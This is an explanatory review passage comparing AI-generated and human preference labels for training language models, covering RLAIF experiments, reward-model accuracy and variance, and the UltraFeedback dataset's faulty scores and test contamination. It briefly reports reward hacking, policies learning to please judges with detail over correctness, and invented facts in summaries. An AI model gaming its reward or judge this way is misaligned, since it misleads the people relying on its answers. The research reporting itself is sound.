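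| Who judged | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of students | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |

The average win rates from GPT-4 and the students differ by only three points because larger differences on individual datasets largely cancel. GPT-4 gave the model a win rate 11 points lower than the students did on Evol-Instruct and almost 15 points higher on UltraChat. Loss rates also differ in opposite directions. On Evol-Instruct, the model lost 14.3% of comparisons according to the students and 34.1% according to GPT-4, while on UltraChat the figures were 34.1% and 21.9%. The percentages imply that each of these two sets had fewer than 100 pairs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but noise is unlikely to explain why GPT-4's loss rate on Evol-Instruct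 is more than double the students'.

On UltraChat-style conversations, GPT-4's labels favoured this model much more than people's did, which matters to a developer using them to choose training data. The average hides this difference and makes GPT-4 look like a good substitute for the students. Adding Claude as a second judge would not have exposed the problem, because its labels favoured the model even more on UltraChat.

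Identical win rates are weak evidence that a person and an AI judge agree on individual labels. Suppose both compare the same ten pairs of responses. If the person prefers the new model in pairs 1 to 6 and the judge prefers it in pairs 5 to 10, both give it a win rate of 60%, but they agree only on pairs 5 and 6.

The same figures show why chance agreement needs to be calculated from the actual verdicts. Cui and colleagues put it at 33%, which would be right if wins, ties and losses were equally common. With the mix of verdicts that GPT-4 and the students gave on Evol-Instruct, it is 45%.

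The researchers then sorted the pairs by type of task. GPT-4's labels mostly matched the students' on writing and question answering. On reasoning tasks (coding, mathematics and logic), GPT-4's labels included fewer ties than the students' and more losses for the model.

Reasoning questions have right answers, so an expert worked out the answer to each one to check whether GPT-4 or the students had judged more accurately. A model won if only its answer was right, and the two tied if both were right or both were wrong. By this standard UltraLM-13B-PPO won 42.1% of comparisons, tied 26.3% and lost 31.6%, which was close to the students' verdicts. GPT-4 had probably been picking winners between answers that were equally right or equally wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones are far better at mathematics and code, but checking a judge against correct answers, where they exist, is still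 a better test than checking it against anyone's opinion.

### Ranking training methods

Another way to check AI labels is to test whether they lead to the same conclusions as human labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *AlpacaFarm*, an early attempt to let researchers develop training methods without paying for human feedback. They simulated a pool of annotators by giving several OpenAI models different prompts. The simulated annotators matched the majority vote of human annotators about 65% of the time. Unlike the UltraFeedback study, *AlpacaFarm* also measured how often a person left out of the vote matched it, which was about 66% of the time.

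The researchers then trained models with a range of methods, once using simulated labels and once using human labels. Simulated annotators ranked the first group of models, and people ranked the second. The methods came out in almost the same order both times, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means an identical order.

A judge can rank methods well while getting many individual pairs wrong, because each method's win rate averages over hundreds of prompts and scattered mistakes mostly cancel out. The mistakes don't cancel out if one method produces more of something the judge is biased toward, such as length, so a judge that ranked 2023's methods well may not rank later ones well.

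*AlpacaFarm* also showed that a judge can be too consistent for deciding how long to train a policy. With human labels, optimizing the policy harder against its reward model eventually made its responses worse. This decline did not appear with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, so a developer relying on them would have trained for too long. *AlpacaFarm* reproduced the decline by varying the annotators and flipping a quarter of the labels at random.

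### Agreement by task

Agreement varies a lot with the kind of judgment. RewardBench, the test set from the previous section, groups its pairs into four categories. Chat sets a good response against a bad one, and Chat-Hard a great response against a merely good one. Safety concerns when to refuse an unsafe request, and Reasoning sets correct answers to mathematics and coding problems against incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues list these accuracies for three general-purpose models from 2024:

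| Judge | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.1% | 76.1% | 88.1% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.4% | 74.0% | 81.6% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 97.2% | 70.2% | 82.8% | 86.0% |

All three judges were nearly perfect at telling good responses from bad ones, but 20 to 27 points less accurate at telling great responses from good ones. As policies improve, more of the pairs that need labels are hard ones, so a judge's accuracy on an old set of pairs will tend to overstate its accuracy on new ones. The best specialized reward model in the same list scored 91.4% on Chat-Hard, so higher accuracy on hard pairs was already possible in 2024.

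Expert work is even harder to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

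At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points, though few pairs met that condition. Filtering matters here as it does for summaries, but this time the researchers estimated human agreement on the filtered pairs.

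Recordings of the discussions help separate mistakes from real differences in judgement. Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of disagreements to one researcher misreading the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to someone not knowing the relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. More careful reading would resolve some of the disagreements in the first three categories but very few in the last two.

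The final benchmark has 92 pairs. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. People agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate is rough because for many pairs no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew one score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the person whose label was being checked, and compared the two scores. They think this slightly understates human agreement.

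With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of nine or ten points. The gap between 60% and 77% is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It is less certain that Fable 5 does better than chance. If 19 models had all guessed at random on every pair, the best could be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 does better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time.

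Some of the errors have identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although both they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggest that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked.

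A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to form a considered opinion. People spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might raise both figures, but nobody has shown that it would close the gap between them.

No model that Baig and colleagues tested came close to the 77% estimated for people. But ordinary human labels would not be an easy substitute, because even the experts agreed with one another only 53% of the time until they talked and set aside the pairs they were unsure about.

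## Reinforcement learning with AI labels compared with human labels

Developers care about the trained policy, which agreement rates don't measure. The direct test is to train two policies on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with AI labels, and ask people which policy's outputs they prefer. Lee and colleagues ran this test at Google in 2023. Their study is still the usual reference, and Liu, Shi and Sun cite it in their 2026 review for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue.

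### The Google experiment

Lee and colleagues used pairs of responses that people had already labelled for three tasks. They took 92,000 pairs from OpenAI for summarizing Reddit posts, and over 40,000 training pairs from each of two Anthropic datasets for helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They then had PaLM 2 L label the same pairs, using the prompt that had worked best for each task. This gave them two training sets per task with the same responses, one with human labels and one with AI labels.

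The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels and then trained a policy against it. All the reward models and policies were PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model than the judge. They trained both policies with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, using the same settings.

The two setups differed in using soft labels from the AI but hard labels from humans. They also differed on summaries, where the reward model trained on AI labels started from the SFT model, while the one trained on human labels started from plain PaLM 2 XS. Each used the starting point that gave it higher accuracy, but the choice changed accuracy by only about a point, so it probably mattered little.

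For each new prompt, three human raters then ranked the policies' responses without ties. For harmlessness, they instead marked each response separately as harmful or harmless, because many responses were equally safe.

| Task and measure | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
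| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless dialogue: SFT responses rated harmless | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLHF responses rated harmless | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless dialogue: RLAIF responses rated harmless | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, the differences between RLAIF and RLHF were not statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, RLAIF did significantly better.

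The length correction matters most for summaries. The SFT model's summaries averaged 132 characters, against 164 for RLAIF and 161 for RLHF, and people often prefer the longer of two summaries. Lee and colleagues fitted a curve that uses the ratio of the two lengths to predict whether a summary wins, then used it to estimate the win rate at equal length. This removed more than half of each policy's lead over SFT. The correction is rough because a longer summary can win by covering more of the post, in which case the correction also removes some real quality.

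"Not significantly different" is also compatible with a gap of several points. When Lee and colleagues measured RLHF against SFT on summaries again in another experiment, the length-corrected win rate was 67% instead of 61%. A policy trained on the same kind of AI labels scored 63% in one experiment and 59% in another. Given that variation, the results make a large difference between human and AI labels unlikely on these two tasks, but they can't rule out a small one in either direction.

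The harmlessness result is harder to interpret. A policy that refused every request would score close to 100%, because the raters gave no credit for being useful. The 12-point lead shows that the judge's labels trained the policy to avoid harmful responses, but it doesn't measure how much helpfulness the policy lost.

Lee and colleagues also read summaries from the two policies. The RLHF policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The RLAIF policy wrote more run-on sentences and sometimes ended with a question, "How do I get over this?", that was not in the original post. Raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the scores did not differ significantly between the two policies.

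### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The paper's appendices contain a puzzle. Lee and colleagues tested how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response that a person had chosen, on pairs kept out of training:

| Labels used in training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| AI | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |

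The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices than those trained on human labels on every task, by up to eight points, but the policies trained against them did as well or better.

In a comparison between two sets of AI labels, the more accurate reward model produced the policy whose summaries people liked less. One set of labels came from the short prompt without reasoning and agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time. The other came from the detailed prompt with reasoning and agreed 78.0% of the time. The reward model trained on the short-prompt labels was more accurate (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred summaries from the policy trained with the detailed-prompt labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length.

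Lower label quality also hurt the policy less than expected. With PaLM 2 XS, a weak judge, labels matched human preferences only 62.7% of the time and the reward model was 66.4% accurate, but the resulting policy beat SFT 68% of the time. After the length correction, its win rate was 59%, the same as with the large judge.

Part of the explanation may be that the test favours reward models trained on human labels. The held-out labels come from the same pool of labellers as the training labels, so a reward model can raise its test accuracy by learning that pool's habits. Learning those habits doesn't help later if the people who rate the policy don't share them.

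Another problem with the test is that OpenAI's labellers had compared summaries written by other models, while in reinforcement learning the reward model scores what the policy itself writes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how much this matters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, written by the small Pythia model they were about to train, and pairs from UltraFeedback. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for human preference.

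| Share of prompts with on-policy pairs | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Reward variance | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.438 | 0.314 |

The reward model that scored best on UltraFeedback responses scored worst on the policy's own responses. Reward models like this trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

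The last row of the table points to another property that accuracy misses. Reward variance measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two such responses:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

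Suppose a policy is equally likely to write three responses, which people would rank A, B, C from best to worst. One reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, because the rest of its scale covers nonsense that the policy never writes. Another scores them 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, which reverses A and B. The policy learns very little from the first model because all three responses earn nearly the same reward, but it quickly learns from the second to stop writing C.

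Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, so it grows as the variance shrinks. In the example, the second model's variance is about 1,600 times larger, so its lower bound is about 12 times smaller, other things being equal.

Their experiments fit the theory. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. The negative correlation depends partly on a reward model that the researchers deliberately built to rank responses perfectly but score them very close together. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because an inaccurate reward model eventually pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best,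 with a correlation of 0.94.

This could explain the Google result, but Lee and colleagues measured neither reward variance nor accuracy on the policy's own summaries. Reasoning tends to make a judge's labels more extreme, so the detailed prompt may have produced a reward model with wider gaps between scores. The 59% could also be luck, since it comes from comparing only two policies.

### Limits of the comparison

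The policies were small models from 2023, and the summaries were at most a few sentences long. All the labels came from judges in the same model family as the policies. The result therefore provides little evidence about long answers, code or expert questions, where judges were less reliable (see the previous section).

An AI model also helped choose which version of each policy, RLAIF and RLHF, people would see. Lee and colleagues picked four high-reward checkpoints (saved versions) from each training run, had a language model compare their responses with the SFT model's, and looked at about a dozen examples themselves. Using AI to help choose the RLHF checkpoint may have made the two policies more alike than they would have been if people had chosen it.

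The comparison also didn't test human labels under the best conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic had collected them for their own models, while a developer doing RLHF from scratch would ask people about responses from its own policy. But the comparison also put AI labels at a disadvantage by using equal numbers of both, although the money spent on human labels would have bought at least ten times as many from the AI judge.

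For summaries and helpful dialogue, the final measure was which response raters preferred, not whether either was good enough. A policy can therefore win more of these comparisons while giving more wrong answers.

### Preferred more often, satisfactory less often

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent trained a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. As is usual, they had the judge reason before scoring and showed it each pair of responses in both orders. Human evaluators then compared the trained model's response to each of 240 Chinese prompts with the SFT model's. They also marked whether the trained model's response was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and actually helpful.

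| Model | Win rate against SFT | Satisfactory responses |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 62.9% |
| Basic RLAIF, early in training | 51.5% | 62.5% |
| Basic RLAIF, middle | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| Basic RLAIF, late | 54.4% | 54.6% |
| HRLAIF | 56.9% | 65.0% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the RLAIF model's responses to the SFT model's, but they found fewer of them satisfactory, 140 compared with the SFT model's 151. That difference could be chance. Standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding give stronger evidence of a decline. The model's average score on four of them fell from 47.3 to 39.4 over 360 training steps.

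Two examples show how a model can gain on one measure and lose on the other. All the models correctly worked out the cost of a haircut with a tip, and the RLAIF model won the comparison by adding an explanation. When asked for the next line of a classical poem, it also added a long commentary, but parts of the commentary were wrong, so the evaluators marked the response as unsatisfactory.

Li and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. They had people check 500 pairs from each main category. The judge chose correctly on 78.1% of pairs for open questions, but on only 55.6% for mathematics and 48.1% for multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. It was right on 56.6% of the remaining pairs, which included reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries. The judge tended to pick the more detailed and better-presented response, whether or not it was correct.

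Their remedy, hybrid RLAIF (HRLAIF), gives the judge the known answer to each mathematics or multiple-choice question. A response with the right answer always beats one with a wrong answer. If both answers are right, the judge compares the reasoning, and if both are wrong, the pair is left out of the loss. Label accuracy rose to 80.0% on mathematics and 82.2% on multiple-choice questions. The new policy kept most of the gain in win rate, produced 156 satisfactory responses out of 240, and held its average test score at 47.3. Better labels may not explain all of these results, because the HRLAIF model also trained on 1,000 extra harmful prompts.

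Satisfaction did not consistently fall most in the categories with the worst labels. With basic RLAIF, it did not change on mathematics and fell by only one response out of 20 on multiple-choice questions, but it fell by three out of 20 on both classification and information extraction. Each category had too few prompts to determine which bad labels caused the losses.

Li and colleagues did not train a model on human labels, so their results don't show that human labels would have prevented the drop. Their evaluators preferred the responses of a model that failed more often. If those evaluators had labelled the training pairs, the policy might also have learned to favour presentation over correctness, though perhaps to a lesser degree. A current judge would make far fewer mistakes on such questions than GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but raters evaluating a model still need to check whether answers are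 correct as well as choose which they prefer.

### Where human labels came out ahead

*AlpacaFarm* made a similar comparison to Google's but got a different result. It used PPO to train two policies from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, one on human labels and one on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. When people compared the models with an older OpenAI model, the policy trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on GPT-4's labels 50%, and the SFT model 44%. GPT-4's labels therefore produced about half as much improvement over the SFT model as human labels did.

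The five-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so the true difference may be smaller. The human labels also had an advantage they lacked at Google, because the same pool of 16 crowdworkers supplied the training labels and judged the finished models. The policy was therefore trained on the preferences of the people who would rate it. A company whose labellers resemble its users might get some of the same benefit.

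Noise mattered too. A policy trained on *AlpacaFarm*'s deliberately noisy simulated labels won only 43% of the time, no better than SFT.

### Later comparisons

Nobody seems to have repeated Google's experiment and published the results with a current frontier model as the judge and human raters evaluating the final outputs. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 each change an important part of the setup, and most use DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

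The gap between AI and human labels seems to depend on the task. In *RLTHF* (2025), models trained on GPT-4o's labels had a 59.2% win rate over an SFT model on summaries, close to the 60.2% for models trained on human labels. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rates were 49.2% and 55.7%, so the AI labels brought no gain over SFT. This agrees with Google's results on summaries but not on dialogue.

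The training method can also affect which labels give better results. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes labelling with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation on Anthropic's dialogue data, training with IPO, a variant of DPO, gave better results with the probe's labels than with 50,000 original labels. With DPO itself, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the probe's labels gave worse results than the original labels but clearly better results than random ones.

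For image generation, *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a blind test in which people preferred a model trained entirely on human labels to one trained on three-quarters AI labels, both overall and for visual quality and following the prompt. Training on the AI labels had shifted the other model towards stylized, illustration-like pictures.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic training examples at equal cost. For helpfulness, $1,000 pays for 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, and used another language model, gpt-oss-20b, to compare the models' outputs with reference responses.

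At every budget where both were tested, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. Performance with synthetic data peaked within a few hundred dollars, and spending more could lower it. One model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget rose to $1,000. Performance with human data improved more slowly but kept improving. With 10,000 human examples, costing $13,000, two of the three models passed the best result from synthetic data on helpfulness. None did so on summaries, where Llama-3.1-8B reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

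These results favour synthetic data for a small budget, but they don't isolate the effect of the labels. A language model both wrote the synthetic responses and chose between them, while many of the human-labelled summaries came from 2020 models. An AI judge also decided the winners, and it may have the same preferences as the AI judge that labelled the data. Two of the researchers checked its decisions on 50 comparisons per task and agreed with it about as often as with each other, but that sample is too small to rule out shared preferences between the two judges.

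The source of the human labels also mattered. Models trained on Stanford Human Preferences, which infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, performed worse than they had before that training. Lee and colleagues had earlier tried the same dataset and, after correcting for length, found no meaningful improvement over SFT with either its human labels or AI labels.

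## UltraFeedback: building an AI-labelled preference dataset

Google's experiment reused responses that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected for people to label. When Cui and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, built UltraFeedback in 2023, they had to gather prompts and responses before a judge could label them. Open-source developers had few alternatives at the time, because existing preference datasets were small, covered a single task such as summarization, or recorded only votes from an online community. UltraFeedback supplied the preference pairs for Zephyr, a small chat model from Hugging Face, and researchers were still training on it in 2026.

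### Prompts and responses

The dataset has 63,967 instructions from six public collections. Cui and colleagues drew 20,000 from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and 10,000 each from UltraChat and Evol-Instruct, two sets of instructions written largely by language models. They added all the questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and the training questions from FalseQA, which are based on false premises. The remaining instructions came from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks.

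Four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, then answered each instruction. The pool ranged from GPT-4, ChatGPT and Google's Bard to weak open models such as Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. It included several sizes of the same model, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

This mixture of models makes it harder for a reward model to learn style in place of quality. If every good response came from one model, the reward model could be accurate just by detecting that model's writing patterns, such as its opening phrases. Models from one family tend to write alike, but the larger ones usually give better answers, so the same style appears in both good and bad responses. But the mixture only weakens the link between style and quality. The GPT models had the highest average scores on every aspect, so patterns peculiar to them would still predict a high score.

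To vary the responses further, Cui and colleagues gave each model a principle to follow, such as admitting uncertainty or being engaging. They wrote one principle for each aspect of quality and had GPT-4 write ten more like each one.

### The scores

GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on four aspects:

- Instruction-following: whether the response does what the user asked, within any restrictions.
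- Truthfulness: whether it fits the facts and the text in the prompt.
- Honesty: whether it expresses uncertainty where it should.
- Helpfulness: whether it gives useful and correct information.

The prompt defined each score. For instruction-following, a 1 meant the response was irrelevant, a 4 meant it had minor deviations, and a 5 meant it met every requirement. GPT-4 also had to give a rationale for each score.

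Each scoring prompt covered one aspect and contained all four responses. A judge's scale can drift between runs, so a response that scores 3 in one run might score 4 in another, and the difference between two responses scored separately may be noise. Scoring them together holds both to one standard. It doesn't remove the judge's bias toward certain positions, lengths or styles, which Cui and colleagues acknowledge could still make the labels inaccurate.

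In one example, a user asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a 3 to a short answer from Falcon-40B, a 4 to its own somewhat longer answer, and a 5 to the still longer answers from Llama 2 70B and UltraLM-13B. In its rationales, it criticized the first two for lacking detail, although the user had asked only for the consensus. This is only one example, but GPT-4 seems to have rewarded detail in a score meant to measure something else.

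GPT-4 also read each response separately, wrote a critique in the role of a teacher, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. Each response therefore has two measures of quality, the mean of its four aspect scores and the overall score, and the two often disagree.

By a rough estimate, labelling the dataset with GPT-4 cost about $17,000, not counting the scoring guidelines and the rationales. An instruction and its four responses average about 1,400 tokens. GPT-4 read them once for each aspect, then read each response again to write a critique of about 143 tokens. At the 2023 prices given earlier, that comes to 26 cents per instruction. At the human annotation rate that Lee and colleagues used, paying one person to read each set of responses once would have cost about $150,000.

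### Binarisation

Reward models and DPO usually train on pairs, so the scores have to become choices. Four responses make six possible pairs. Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model on 340,025 pairs, 89% of the possible total, and the missing ones were presumably ties. They kept the size of the preference by adding a margin $m$ to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

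The margin is the difference between GPT-4's scores for the two responses, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 0.5 higher than the rejected one. The loss is 0.55 if the margin is 0.2 and 0.97 if the margin is 1, so training widens the reward model's score gap more for pairs that GPT-4 rated far apart.

Most later users keep only one pair of responses per prompt and drop the scores, a step called binarisation. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) take the response with the highest mean score as the chosen one and pick the rejected one at random from the other three. The resulting dataset has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026).

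Here is an invented set of scores for one prompt:

| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.50 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4.25 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.25 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 1 |

Response A has the highest mean score, so it becomes the chosen response, and B, C and D each have a one in three chance of becoming the rejected one. If D is drawn, the two mean scores differ by 3 points. If B is drawn, they differ by only 0.25, and A is preferred because it is more helpful, although B is more truthful and more honest. Standard DPO treats the two pairs alike because the binarised data no longer contains the scores.

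### Should the rejected response be the worst one?

Tunstall and colleagues preferred a random choice to always choosing D because it makes the data more diverse and the training objective more challenging, even though the pairs are less clear.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested how much the choice of responses in each preference pair matters. They collected five responses to each of about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. Pairing the best response with the worst gave a win rate of 36.5% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and pairing it with the second best gave 33.6%. The chosen response mattered far more. With the worst response always rejected, using the second worst instead of the best as the chosen response cut the win rate from 36.5% to 25.8%.

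Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of rejected responses has a limited effect. Still, rejecting the worst response gave the best result on four of their five benchmarks, so it seems to have a small advantage. A random choice would probably fall in between. They also cite earlier work by Khaki and colleagues in which the two methods performed about equally well.

A larger quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses may help mainly because the chosen response tends to be better. When Pan and colleagues widened the gap but kept the chosen responses fixed, the win rate rose by 0.8 to 1.4 points. When they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap similar, it rose by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

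*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), by contrast, found little overall difference between training on UltraFeedback responses from only the strongest, only the middling or only the weakest models. This suggests that GPT-4's choices between responses mattered more than the quality of the responses. Pan and colleagues had added responses from outside the dataset, so their best and worst responses may have differed more.

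Newer methods choose which responses to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, then used a reward model to estimate the quality of each response and the uncertainty of that estimate. It sent the judge only two responses per prompt, instead of four, picking a pair that was likely to differ a lot. The judge's labels were then used to improve the reward model for the next batch. This matched or beat older methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

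Pairs that are close in quality are easier to mislabel. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored the pairs in several public datasets with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and three other general datasets, the chosen response got the higher score only 70–80% of the time. One of the four, HelpSteer, has human labels, so the problem is not limited to AI feedback. Some of the disagreements will be the reward model's mistakes.

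### Predicting human choices

Besides comparing GPT-4 with three students, Cui and colleagues tested whether a reward model trained on UltraFeedback could predict which responses people had chosen in four other datasets. The model started from Llama 2 13B. These are its accuracies with three sets of training data:

| Training data | Anthropic helpful dialogue | WebGPT | Summaries | Stanford Human Preferences | Average |
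|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 66.7% | 65.1% | 66.8% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback aspect scores and human data | 71.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 71.0% |
| UltraFeedback overall scores and human data | 71.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 73.6% | 69.9% |

Without any human preference data, the model averaged 66.8% accuracy, compared with 60.1% for the best earlier open model with results on all four datasets.

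Mixing in about 410,000 human-labelled pairs raised the average to 71.0%, but this doesn't show that human labels are better in general. The extra pairs came from the training portions of three of the four datasets, and nearly all of the gain was on those three. On the fourth, WebGPT, a set of answers to questions written with the help of web search, accuracy rose by 0.1 points. The model seems to have learned the habits of particular labellers from the human data, as may have happened in Google's experiment.

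The overall scores did worse than the aspect scores on WebGPT. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because rating separate aspects is more precise, or because scoring four responses together is more consistent. The overall scores also had a fault that the researchers had not yet found.

### The faulty scores

The data company Argilla found the fault in late 2023 by sorting the chosen responses by score and reading the top ones. According to Argilla's *Introducing Notus*, some responses with an overall score of 10 had very negative critiques. Their scores had probably been changed from 1 to 10. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples. In the invented table above, the error would change D's overall score to 10, making the worst response the chosen one.

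Zephyr's released data almost certainly used the overall score, although Tunstall and colleagues wrote that it used the mean of the four aspect scores, which would have avoided this problem. Argilla found the faulty scores in Zephyr's training set as well as in the original dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) also describes the binarised set as choosing the response with the highest overall score. According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, the Zephyr team ran an extra experiment to test using the aspect scores instead, after Argilla told them about the problem.

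Argilla made its own pairs from the mean aspect scores. It again picked the rejected response at random but excluded ties, so the chosen response always scored higher. The chosen response differed from Zephyr's for about 30,000 of 63,000 prompts. The 2,000 faulty examples can explain only a small part of that difference. Ties for first place probably explain some of the rest, but GPT-4 also seems to have often picked a different winner depending on how it scored the responses.

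Argilla then trained a model called Notus, starting from the same SFT model as Zephyr and changing only the preference data. On AlpacaEval, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, against 90.6% for Zephyr, a difference smaller than the standard error. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Notus averaged 1.4 points higher than Zephyr across six academic benchmarks, excluding TruthfulQA.

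Replacing almost half of the chosen responses barely changed the chat results. Many of the replacements were probably about as good as the originals. The benchmarks may also be too coarse to show the damage.

### Test questions in the training data

Cui and colleagues had included all of TruthfulQA in the dataset, and the Zephyr team used TruthfulQA as a benchmark. Zephyr came second of 11 models on it, ahead of several up to ten times as large, but only sixth on the science questions of another benchmark, ARC. Lambert, one of Zephyr's developers, pointed out the overlap in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* (posted as natolambert) and said that it probably inflated scores.

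Preference pairs can leak test answers even when the model isn't trained on the answer key itself. Cui and colleagues used TruthfulQA's reference answers to make scoring easier for GPT-4. Responses that match those answers will tend to score higher and be labelled as chosen, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the reference answers.

Cui and colleagues openly named TruthfulQA as a source and advised users to check the data against their own benchmarks. They had removed 48 examples that overlapped with their three chat test sets, but had not checked other benchmarks thoroughly. Notus has the same problem because Argilla learned of the overlap only after training the model. Argilla and the Allen Institute for AI have since released versions without the TruthfulQA questions. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, YodelJudo recommends these versions to another developer.

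### Helpfulness against safety

Harmlessness is not one of the four aspects, and Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety. If one response explains how to do something dangerous and another refuses, the first is likely to score higher for instruction-following and helpfulness. Tunstall and colleagues also did not address safety and aimed only for helpfulness.

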